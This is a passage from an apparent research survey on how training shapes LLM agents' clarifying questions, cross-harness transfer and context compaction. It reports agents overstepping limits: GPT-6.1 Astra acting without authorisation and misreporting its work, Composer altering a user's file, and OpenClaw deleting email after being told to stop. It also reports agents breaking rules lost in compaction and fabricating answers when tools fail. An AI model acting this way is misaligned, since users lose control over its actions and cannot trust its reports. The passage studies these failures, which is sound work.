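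The agent, Seed-OSS-36B, had to find which functions in a program needed changing. After training, it asked questions in all tasks with vague descriptions, up from 50 per cent, and still rarely asked when the description was precise. This is good evidence that it learned to recognise vague descriptions, at least those written by another model. Adding the other two rewards to the task reward improved the interaction more than the solutions. Accuracy on vague tasks (an F1 score) rose from 38.6 to 56.8 with the task reward alone and to 56.3 with all three rewards. The share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user was 42.5 per cent with the task reward alone and 75.6 per cent with all three.

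Trinh and colleagues rewarded the asking itself. They trained Qwen3-32B with 0.3 for each question that hit a gap, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. With four gaps in a task, a hit is worth $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$, so a question raises the expected reward whenever

$$0.55\,p > 0.1\,(1 - p)$$

which means whenever its chance of hitting a gap exceeds about 15 per cent. On 30 held-out tasks in each field, the trained model found more gaps and wasted fewer questions. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and the reverse. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it cannot resolve itself. That goes further than their test allows, because every task had at least three gaps and the model never had to recognise that nothing was missing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026),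 which adds a reward for the information a question gains, trains partly on a dataset where only 16 per cent of the examples are ambiguous. Such a mixture gives a model much more practice at staying quiet.

Imitation may work better than reinforcement learning for teaching models when to ask. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which object a speaker means, and an oracle determines how many questions it needs. Where two questions were necessary, a model trained to imitate the oracle asked exactly two and then answered correctly in 85.9 per cent of cases, compared with 66.0 per cent for GRPO and 62.3 per cent for another reinforcement-learning method, ArCHer. Where three were necessary, the figures were 47.9, 25.0 and 20.0 per cent. However, few real tasks come with an oracle to imitate.

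DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also used imitation. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that compared the loss from acting with the loss from asking. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even in a field left out of the training. But each prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. It had learned to apply the rule, which is easier than learning how far to trust its own judgement.

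### From simulated users to real people

Language models playing users are unusually helpful, since they reply at once in well-formed sentences and rarely show impatience. To measure how much this matters, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant that differed only in the simulated user, then tested them with 283 people. The copy trained with a model prompted to play a user did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 50.6 per cent of comparisons. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1 per cent. The study used general conversations and didn't test whether assistants ask for clarification, but its result is a reason for caution in clarification research, which usually simulates users with a prompted model.

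Researchers tested two of the clarification methods on people, and both brought some benefit. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Those who used the trained model finished 10.4 per cent faster than those who used the original model, and 15.6 per cent faster than those who used the original with a prompt to be proactive. They also rated their documents higher. Because the comparison included the prompted model, the gain can be traced to the training. Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given, which fits its tendency to ask for clarification even when a question is clear.

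Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience for 300 sessions on real software bugs. The trained agent asked at least one question in 98 per cent of its sessions, compared with about 35 per cent for the other agents. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79 per cent of cases. The trained agent's overall rating was 3.75, against 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71 per cent of the bugs, compared with 70 per cent before training.

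Real users also found more of the agent's questions laborious than the researchers had expected from the simulated user, and some called them generic or excessive. Every session began with a short message, so the study shows that people welcome questions about a vague request. It did not test whether the agent would refrain from asking questions after a clear one.

### Claude Code's questions

The largest body of evidence from actual use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On those complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to the study's summary, reposted by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. The software vendor Cosmic gives these two rates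 as 16.4 and 7.1 per cent of turns, which would be consistent with the summary, but its blog is the only source for the exact figures.

Claude also classified why it had stopped. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21 per cent, to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, to ask for credentials or access in 12 per cent, and to get approval for an action in 11 per cent. The last figure may be low because Claude Code's default settings already make the user approve each action, so the model has less reason to ask for permission itself.

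Anthropic writes that "we train Claude to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks", but the study does not describe that training or compare Claude with a version that lacked it. The questions could also come from the system prompt or from Plan Mode, a setting in which Claude proposes a plan before it acts. Anthropic names Plan Mode as a possible influence. Claude may also ask often without asking at the right times. The study cannot count how often Claude guessed when it should have asked, and on HiL-Bench's programming tasks Opus 4.6 left about two-thirds of the gaps unresolved.

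### Written rules and developers' prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both treat asking a person as a tradeoff. In its Model Spec, as revised in 2025, OpenAI asks the model to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the burden of a question. It also asks agents to keep to an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers the side effects they may cause and when they must pause for approval. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime, such as making its choices easy to reverse, and says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

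Such documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they behave after training. Developers can also write prompts that tell a model to go on without asking, as AutoGPT's did. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 included a sample instruction to carry on when uncertain, choose the most reasonable assumption and report it afterwards. That can be sensible for a task that runs overnight, provided a wrong assumption is easy to undo.

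Prompts can also make a model more careful. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and allowed it more reasoning. It then chose correctly between acting and asking 87.1 per cent of the time, up from 64.7 per cent. Well-timed questions in a product may therefore come as much from the system prompt as from the weights.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

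In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In internal tests, it continued tasks without asking for permission. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes used external tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also worse than its predecessor at reporting truthfully what it had done. These accounts all come from one *Wall Street Journal* report and give no figures.

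The model had meanwhile become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. We would expect this from the argument about outcome rewards, since a reward for finishing also favours finishing without permission. But OpenAI had not yet found the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will investigate and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, so OpenAI evidently thinks training can correct the fault.

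GPT-6 Astra had a clean record in OpenAI's test of authorised targets, but the next version, though more capable, did worse at staying in scope.

### A weaker case than for compaction and delegation

For research models, the evidence that training changes when a model asks is about as good as the evidence on summaries and delegation. CollabLLM and the agent trained by Sun and colleagues both outperformed their untrained versions, and both were tested with real people, unlike the models in the compaction and delegation experiments.

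The evidence is weaker for models that companies have released. Composer, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 at least have published descriptions of their training methods. The autonomy study says only that Claude is trained to ask questions. For GPT-6.1 Astra, there is only a published account of a failure and a plan to correct it.

The evidence is weakest for training models to ask for permission. CollabLLM, HiL-Bench and the work of Sun and colleagues all reward questions that help the agent find out what the user wants. They do not reward an agent for stopping when it knows what to do and can do it but lacks the authority. An ordinary outcome reward would score an unauthorised run as a success, so the developer has to detect and penalise the violation separately. A convincing experiment would use tasks that the model can complete either by a forbidden shortcut or by a permitted route that requires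 asking a question, and would compare the model before and after training with the same tools and prompt.

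## Whether the learned behaviours carry over to new tools and harnesses

Researchers who train a model to summarise, delegate or ask questions usually test it in the harness they used for training. But customers may run the same model with different tools, prompts and ways of storing the history. Most experiments on such changes test ordinary tool calls, so they are only indirect evidence about the three behaviours.

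### Four changes a test can make

Suppose a developer trains an agent to book flights with a tool called search_flights. The developer could then test it with a tool for finding trains, which is new but of a familiar kind. Success would show that the agent can use a tool from its description without practising with it first. The developer could also keep the flight tool but rename it Tool_2A3D, or make it return plain text instead of structured data. Success on this second test would show only that the agent's skill did not depend on a particular name or output format. Failure would be more informative, because the job is the same.

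The developer could also move the agent to a new harness, which changes the system prompt, the format of tool calls, the handling of the history and the rule for stopping all at once. Success would show that the skill works outside the training software, but a failure would be hard to trace to any one of these changes. Finally, the developer could give the agent a new kind of task, such as registering patients at a clinic. Success would suggest that the agent had learned a general procedure (search, choose, confirm) and not just how to book flights.

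*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, distinguishes between tests on new tasks, new tools and new environments. It adds that a model has to understand the documentation to use an unseen tool and cannot rely on memorised calls.

Each of these tests also needs the untrained model as a control, because the new conditions may be harder for any model. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with labels such as func_7 and tested agents that had no special training. Performance dropped by about 3 per cent on a collection of 1,200 functions with detailed descriptions, and to nearly zero on two collections with generic descriptions. A researcher who saw only the drop to nearly zero after a training run might wrongly blame the training.

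### Synthetic tools and simulated users

Developers try to make tool use carry over to new tools by training on a wide variety of them. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot AI collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and had models invent more than 20,000 others. The real ones used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Models also wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, played users with different ways of talking, and simulated what the tools would return. K2 then learned by imitating the runs that a judge model approved.

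DeepSeek went further with DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 by generating whole environments for reinforcement learning. An agent built a database, wrote tools for using it, and set tasks that were hard to solve but easy for a program to check, such as planning a trip within a budget. This produced 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. In a separate experiment, training only on these tasks improved results on three tool-use benchmarks, while training only on programming and search did not. DeepSeek says its training had not included those benchmarks' environments or tools, which would make the experiment a test on held-out tools, but outsiders cannot check this.

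A good score on a new benchmark does not show that a model can use unseen tools unless the benchmark's tools were absent from its training data, because new questions may require tools the model has already seen. A developer who gathers thousands of public MCP tools for training may well include some that a benchmark also uses, since benchmarks draw on the same public supply. Even if the developer excludes them, the pretraining text probably includes documentation for popular services. Showing that the tools are new to the model would require comparing their names, descriptions and arguments with those in the training data, and publishing the overlap.

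*OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer tasks. Its agents proposed everyday jobs such as updating a helpdesk ticket, built an environment and a checking program for each, and repaired any task that failed a trial run. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 892 example runs and then used reinforcement learning on 343 tasks. They tested it on real tool servers with the 89 tasks from the MCPAtlas benchmark that run on its default servers, which need no outside credentials.

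The untrained model solved 11 of these tasks (12.4 per cent), the model trained by imitation solved 21 (23.6 per cent), and the final model solved 25 (28.1 per cent). Most of the gain came from imitation, and the four extra tasks solved after reinforcement learning could be due to chance. In the same comparison, published in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 solved 68.5 per cent. Yu and colleagues' training clearly helped with real tools, but the result doesn't establish that those tools were new to the model.

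*AdaReasoner* (2026), a method for training models on visual tasks, tries to stop them from relying on the names of tools and their arguments. It replaces those names with random strings, so that GetWeather might become Func_X7a2, and has another model reword the descriptions. The model being trained then has to choose a tool by what its description means.

### Renamed tools and changed rules

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested what happens when tools change after training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B by imitation and another with GRPO, on tasks involving looking up places and doing simple calculations. The 880 test examples contained kinds of change absent from the 6,050 training examples.

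In one test, Lv and colleagues replaced tool names with random identifiers. In another, they kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid using the tool. In both tests, the model trained by imitation often called the wrong tool. The model trained with GRPO made fewer errors, but it too became less robust as training went on. Small changes in format, such as renaming the field "arguments" to "args", did little harm to either model's performance.

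The model trained with GRPO was also better at following new rules. When the researchers changed the multiplier in a tool's description from 0.5 to 0.1, the model usually applied the new value, and when a tool's reply redirected it to another tool, it switched. But when the researchers reversed the required order of two tool calls, both models did much worse. They often used the order from training even though the documentation stated the new one.

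The table below compares the imitation-trained model with a version whose training examples also included renamed tools, unexpected replies and tasks it should refuse. The first three columns give the change in accuracy from the familiar setting, in percentage points. The last column gives the percentage of impossible tasks the model refused.

| Model | Description forbids the tool | Redirected to another tool | Tool order reversed | Impossible task refused |
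|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary imitation, 800 steps | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| Imitation with varied examples, 800 steps | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

The larger losses after ordinary imitation do not prove that training made the model worse in the changed settings. Lv and colleagues report that trained models became almost perfect in the familiar setting, so their scores could drop further. A model that drops from 98 to 48 per cent still beats one that drops from 60 to 30. The comparison between the two imitation-trained versions is more useful, because it shows that the choice of examples can prevent most of the loss. However, this comparison covers one small model in an artificial environment, so the size of the benefit may differ for larger agents.

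### The same model in another harness

Yu and colleagues trained two copies of their model on the same tasks with the same recipe, one only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight harness for everyday tasks, and the other in three harnesses. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on ClawEval, with gains over the untrained model in brackets.

| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
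| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 (+13.5) | 14.7 (+3.3) | 16.8 (+4.6) |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 (+16.0) | 20.9 (+9.5) | 32.5 (+20.3) |

Training in ZeroClaw alone did help in the two unfamiliar harnesses, but much less than training in them. In Codex, it produced less than a quarter of the gain from training in all three:

$$\frac{16.8 - 12.2}{32.5 - 12.2} = \frac{4.6}{20.3} \approx 0.23$$

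The share was about 0.35 in OpenClaw, perhaps because ZeroClaw is a simplified version of it. Part of the difficulty was access to the tools. The researchers could register the benchmark's tools directly in ZeroClaw, but in OpenClaw and Codex the model had to learn about them from skill files, so an agent could know which tool it needed and still have trouble calling it.

Yu and colleagues argue that training in a variety of harnesses makes a model more robust. Training in three harnesses raised the ZeroClaw score slightly, which supports their claim. But the model had practised in all three, so without a test in a fourth, the results do not show that variety helps in a harness the model has never used.

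In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recorded attempts from four coding harnesses, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified in those four and in a fifth, minimal harness held out of training. They also compared calculating advantages within each harness with calculating them across harnesses. Suppose all four attempts at a task succeed in harness A and all four fail in harness B. If attempts are compared only within a harness, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If all eight are pooled, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Pooling extracts more signal from the same data, but some of that signal may reward the model merely for having worked in the easier harness.

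Whether the code pooled the harnesses or kept them separate made little difference. Averaged over the four training harnesses, reinforcement learning added 0.48 percentage points when they were kept separate and 0.77 when they were pooled. In the fifth harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, and both confidence intervals included zero. Average scores in the four training harnesses ranged from 2.14 per cent in Aider to 9.27 per cent in OpenHands, so the harness affected scores much more than the training did.

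This is weak evidence against training in several harnesses, because the model improved so little in the familiar ones that there was almost nothing to transfer. It also learned from a fixed set of old attempts instead of trying new ones as it improved, although refreshing the data once brought no detectable benefit.

Training can even make a model perform worse in another harness. *CoTrace* (2026) tested three versions of a model on SWE-bench Lite in mini-swe-agent, a simple third-party harness. The original solved 34.7 per cent of the tasks, the version trained by imitation 24.7 per cent, and the version that also had reinforcement learning 36.7 per cent. In the harness developed alongside it, the imitation-trained version solved 35.0 per cent. Its main problem in mini-swe-agent was stopping without submitting any code changes, which it did on 155 tasks, compared with 64 in its own harness.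 It had apparently learned a way of finishing that didn't suit mini-swe-agent, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it had become worse at programming.

### What moves into the weights

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) separates two kinds of help that a harness can give during training. While a 9-billion-parameter coding model trained, one teacher model wrote advice for particular tasks and another improved the tools and the automatic checks around them. In the final test, the gains from the advice persisted after the researchers removed it, but removing the tools and checks lowered performance by up to 7.7 percentage points. This makes sense, since a model can learn to follow a strategy without being told but can't run a tool that has been removed.

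*Harness-S* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used modified harnesses to teach a model to work better in the original one. Each modification repairs certain failures and sometimes causes others. During training, the model first attempts a task several times in the original harness. If every attempt fails, GRPO gets no training signal, so the system picks several modified harnesses that might help and has the same model try again in those. Any mixture of successes and failures then provides a signal.

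The final test returned the model to the original harness. On AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps, Qwen3.5-4B solved 42.6 per cent of tasks in at least one of three attempts before training. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 60.3 per cent, and retrying failed tasks in the original harness raised it to 61.8 per cent. Retrying them in the modified harnesses raised it to 67.6 per cent, so the extra attempts alone can't explain the gain.

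Choosing the most suitable harness for each task raised the score about 14 points above the original harness's score before training, but only 0.8 points above it after training. This is better evidence of absorption than a shorter system prompt, because Zhang and colleagues measured the value of the extra support both times. Choosing the harness still raised average success per attempt by 4.6 points after training, down from 13.5 before, so the harness continued to make the model more dependable.

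The model also acquired habits that should be useful elsewhere. It looked up a function's documentation before first using it in 67.6 per cent of runs, compared with 38.2 per cent for the model trained with ordinary GRPO. In one case, after learning from a successful password reset on Venmo, it completed the procedure on Amazon, where the ordinary GRPO model left the password unchanged. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, which it had not used in training, it scored higher than the other versions tested but lower than it did in the harness it was trained in.

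Simply mixing harnesses did not work as well. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model half in its original harness and half in Claude Code, its score in the original harness fell to 57.6 per cent on AppWorld, below the score from ordinary GRPO, but rose slightly on SWE-Gym's programming tasks, from 24.4 to 25.6 per cent.

Several developers vary the harness during training to help learned behaviours carry over. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in one harness may become tied to that harness's format for tool calls, or rely on the harness to prompt reflection and decide when to stop. KAT-Coder-V2.5's reinforcement learning therefore varies the call format and the handling of the history. Le and colleagues report that Moonshot AI also varied the harness configuration when it trained Kimi K3.

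### Composer 2 and its home harness

Cursor chose the opposite strategy for Composer 2. To minimise the mismatch between training and use, it trains the model in the harness that customers use, with equivalent tools, and runs a separate copy of its production servers for training. If the model learns how Cursor's search behaves by making millions of tool calls, all of that learning is still useful when customers run the model.

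There is a straightforward reason why this works. Training in harness $H$ maximises

$$J_H(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_{\theta, H}}[R(\tau)]$$

where $p_{\theta,H}$ is the distribution of rollouts that the model and the harness produce together. If customers also use $H$, training improves exactly the quantity they care about. But the model can raise $J_H$ by becoming a better programmer or by learning the peculiarities of $H$, and the score is the same either way. Only a test in another harness can separate the two.

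Cursor's own results show how large the ambiguity can be. Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further, first with more pretraining on code and then with reinforcement learning. The table compares Composer 2 with two sets of scores for Kimi K2.5.

| Model and test setting | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | Terminal-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | 73.0 | 50.8 |
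| Composer 2 in Cursor's harness | 73.7 | 61.7 |

In Cursor's harness, Composer 2 leads Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. Against the score Moonshot AI reports for Kimi K2.5, the lead is 0.7 points. Much of the apparent gain on this benchmark could therefore come from fitting the model to Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, the lead is at least 10.9 points in both comparisons, so adaptation to the harness is a less likely explanation. Moonshot AI may have used other settings that differed too, so this is a rough estimate. A proper comparison would need Composer 2's score outside Cursor's harness, which Cursor's main results do not include.

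Whether the learned behaviours carry over may not matter to Cursor, because it sells the model and the harness together. It would matter to a company that wanted to use the model elsewhere, or to Cursor if it redesigned its tools. Cursor's training harness matches its production harness, with some deliberate exceptions. In training, Cursor checks tool arguments more strictly, and it removes some tools in certain environments so that the model is easier to steer.

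The two strategies can be combined. The developer of the coding models Laguna M.1 and XS.2 first trained them to imitate 1.3 billion tokens of runs from several outside harnesses, then applied reinforcement learning in the harness it ships. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the outside runs kept each harness's own way of starting subagents and compacting the history, and this variety improved generalisation in internal tests.

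### Compaction

Nobody has published a test in which a model trained to summarise in one harness has to do it in another, comparable to Yu and colleagues' test of tool use. The existing evidence concerns smaller changes. SUPO's model benefited from more rounds of summarising than it was trained with, and the folding agent handled more branches than in training. Those results show that the behaviour extends to longer jobs in the same harness. CompactionRL's gains carried over unevenly even between runs with and without compaction.

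Summarising habits learned in one harness may cause problems in another. Composer can leave the plan out of its summaries because Cursor's harness preserves it, but a harness that keeps only the summary would lose the plan. CompactionRL trains a model with the last two turns kept word for word, so the model might summarise recent work too briefly for a harness that deletes those turns.

Training in several harnesses will not necessarily help, because some methods don't train compaction directly. *ClawGym II* (2026) trains a model in both OpenClaw and Claude Code but excludes from training the text the model writes when it compacts the history or acts as a subagent, on the grounds that the final reward is a poor guide to the quality of that work. The model therefore uses two compaction systems but is not directly trained to write summaries for either. Varying how the history is handled, as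 in KAT-Coder-V2.5's training, should at least teach a model to continue from different kinds of shortened context.

A suitable test would compare a model before and after compaction training while changing the wording of the summary request, the token threshold and the material the harness keeps, one at a time. If the trained model lost its advantage when only the wording changed, it would have learned to answer a particular prompt.

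### Delegation

Researchers have at least tested delegation with a different worker model. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small orchestrator, Qwen2.5-7B, to set an intermediate goal, divide it into subtasks and assign each to a worker. The workers also ran on Qwen2.5-7B during training. For part of the evaluation, the researchers ran the workers on GPT-5-mini instead, without retraining the orchestrator.

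Better workers raised scores on GAIA from 20.5 to 45.7 per cent, but they would help almost any orchestrator. The lead over the best competing system is more informative. It was 3.3 points with the original workers and 2.6 with the new ones, so the orchestrator kept most of its advantage. It also improved when Liu and colleagues added a third worker or gave it more detailed descriptions of what each worker could do. MasRouter, another trained system, lost between 7.8 and 9.0 points after the same changes.

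These are good signs that a trained orchestrator can use unfamiliar workers. They are less conclusive about what the training contributed, because Liu and colleagues' main comparisons do not include an untrained orchestrator in the same workflow. The workflow also stayed the same throughout. The harness always required a goal and then a plan with assignments, so the orchestrator did not have to recognise in unfamiliar software that delegation was possible or worthwhile.

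Kimi K2.5's published swarm results also don't show whether delegation carries over to new tools and harnesses, because the Kimi Team tested the model with the same two delegation tools it had used in training. Many harnesses create a subagent and assign its task in a single call, and some let subagents see the main agent's history. To test transfer, researchers could rename the tools, merge them, or change what a subagent inherits, then check whether the model still delegates when it helps and works alone when it doesn't. Counting subagents would not be enough, since a model could keep delegating but do it at the wrong times.

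### Escalation

Training to ask questions carried over to new kinds of task in both Trinh and colleagues' experiment and CollabLLM, though CollabLLM also began to ask for clarification more often when the question was already clear. Neither experiment changed how the agent reaches a person. A model trained to call a tool named ask_human may fail to ask in a harness without that tool, even if it could write an ordinary message or call a tool named request_review that does the same job.

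Lv and colleagues' test of refusal comes closest to testing escalation in changed conditions. They removed necessary information from some requests, and in other tasks they made an essential tool fail with no alternative available. The right response was to say that the task could not be done, which both trained models rarely did. The model trained by imitation tended to ignore the error message, while the one trained with GRPO often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues blame a reward designed on the assumption that every problem has a solution. Outcome rewards discourage models from asking questions in the same way.

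The imitation-trained model learned to refuse impossible tasks only when its training included examples of doing so. Adding these examples raised correct refusals from 0.2 to 99.2 per cent. Varying the tools had almost no effect. Adding only unexpected tool replies raised correct refusals to 1.7 per cent, and adding only renamed tools raised them to 2.1 per cent.

Refusing is still easier than escalating, because an agent that refuses doesn't have to decide whom to ask or what to ask for, or resume the job afterwards. No one has published a direct test, which would involve training a model to ask in one harness and then moving it to another with a different channel for questions. The test would need clear tasks as well as unclear ones, and some actions that require permission.

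## What learned compaction does to instructions and records

After compaction, an agent works from the new context, so it loses any instruction that the summary omits and the harness doesn't supply separately. Training a model to summarise can therefore change which of the user's instructions the agent retains, even though the reward usually depends only on whether the task succeeded.

Let $c$ be an instruction, $S$ a summary and $R$ the final reward. The advantage of keeping $c$ in the summary is

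$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}[R \mid S \text{ with } c] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid S \text{ without } c]$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing build without changing the production server's settings. Training rewards the model for keeping this instruction in its summary only if breaking it makes the tests fail. If the settings have nothing to do with the failure, $\Delta_c$ is zero, and training doesn't encourage the model to keep the instruction. But if changing the settings is a quick way to make the build pass, the agent might succeed in 70 per cent of attempts without the instruction and 50 per cent with it. Then $\Delta_c = -0.2$, and training favours summaries that omit the instruction.

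A trained model might still preserve prohibitions, because a habit of copying requirements carefully could extend to rules that never affected the score. But an outcome reward also reinforces some harmful summaries. When Min and colleagues continued runs with and without each compression, they found that 27 of the 130 compressions in successful runs had lowered the chance of success.

### Composer's summary of the Doom task

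Cassano and Rush published one complete summary written by an early research version of Composer. The user had supplied the source code of *Doom*, a file that saves each frame as an image (doomgeneric_img.c), and a simulated processor to run the finished program (vm.js). The user then asked the agent to "figure out the rest".

A supervisor could learn a lot from this summary. It begins with the goal and lists the files Composer created or changed. Composer also recorded that the program did not work yet. No image had appeared, and the run had ended in an abort routine after about 627 million instructions. Composer listed suspected causes and next steps.

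Composer also wrote that it had changed vm.js, the user's own file. The simulator had run out of memory, so Composer changed how the simulator stores data. Reads outside the valid range now return zero, which Composer wrote "can hide bugs". A supervisor who saw this note would know to check whether the program also runs in the original simulator.

The user had not forbidden changes to vm.js, so changing it was not a clear violation. But Composer's summary calls doomgeneric_img.c "provided" and omits that the user had provided vm.js too. An agent that continued from the summary alone could mistake vm.js for its own work and change it further. Cassano and Rush do not say whether the harness keeps the user's original message.

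Only the full log could show the original code of vm.js, the exact edits, and whether Composer ever tried its program in the unmodified simulator. The log would also let a supervisor check Composer's diagnoses, because the summary omits most of the evidence for them. Cassano and Rush report that Composer solved the task after 170 turns. Composer wrote the summary before then, so it can't show whether the final solution relied on the altered file. Cursor also chose this example to illustrate the method's promise, so other summaries may be less candid.

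### How often instructions survive

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models in the OpenCode harness. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. At each compaction, the harness replaced the whole history with a summary, and another model judged which rules were missing from it.

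On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. The losses accumulate because the model writes each summary from the previous one, and nothing restores a missing rule. Part of the rise may come from GPT models making up a larger share of the later summaries, since they lost the most rules and averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold.

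Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to work through compaction, as it says it did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that training did not stop it from omitting these rules, at least in another company's harness.

Task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed with the compaction threshold. A developer who watched only the scores would miss that rules were being lost, and training on those scores would not correct it. However, the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so the study does not show that losing the rules caused it. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in its summary.

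Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from Claude Code, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them. It lost 6.2 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 36.8 per cent of those on what to leave alone. We would expect this pattern if models keep mainly what they need to finish the job, though we cannot tell from these sessions whether training produced it.

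In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. They studied standing instructions about how an agent does a task, such as showing the user a draft before sending any email. They inserted 15 such instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens from chats, tool use and web research. The compaction methods they tested preserved 17 per cent of the instructions on average. Of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software tasks, no method preserved more than 28.6 per cent.

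The 17 per cent figure is a poor estimate of what happens in a commercial coding agent. The average includes two methods that do not write summaries and kept almost nothing, and the summarisers were mostly small or open models. Many of the chat histories also joined more than a hundred separate conversations. The real Claude Code sessions are a better guide, but a single compaction there still removed about a third of the instructions on conduct.

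### From a missing rule to a forbidden action

An agent may still happen to obey a rule that compaction has removed from its context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often seven models broke rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule that was visible in its full history. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when the model had never received the rule. In a check on five of the models, the rate was zero when the summary preserved the rule and 38 per cent when it did not.

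Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not reading out secret keys. Models already tend to refuse requests that break general norms because of their ordinary safety training, but that training doesn't teach them a particular company's spending limit.

Chen then combined summaries by one model with actions by another. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke an organisation's rule.

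| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM-5.1 rarely broke a rule after reading its own summary, but it broke one in about half of the runs where it read a summary by either of the other models. Each figure is based on only 15 runs, but the difference is large and suggests that training a model to write summaries could make an agent considerably safer or less safe without any other change in its behaviour.

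As the length limit on Chen's summaries fell from 300 words to 15, the share that preserved the rule fell from 88 to 23 per cent. These summaries were much shorter than Composer's, so the results probably exaggerate the risk for such a system. They are still a warning about rewarding brevity, because a prohibition is easy to cut when it doesn't help with the next step.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested compaction with and without the limits in simulated workplaces where a permitted way to complete the task always remained open. None of 100 runs ended in an unauthorised action when compaction preserved the limits, but 87 per cent did when it omitted them. Because the omission was deliberate, the 87 per cent figure shows what can happen when limits are lost, not how often models lose them. Ying and colleagues also found no violations when the forbidden action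 was unavailable, which is true by definition but also explains why a block in the harness still works after a bad summary.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, as Willison quotes her, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting old messages in bulk. Screenshots show it kept running commands while Yue wrote "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW".

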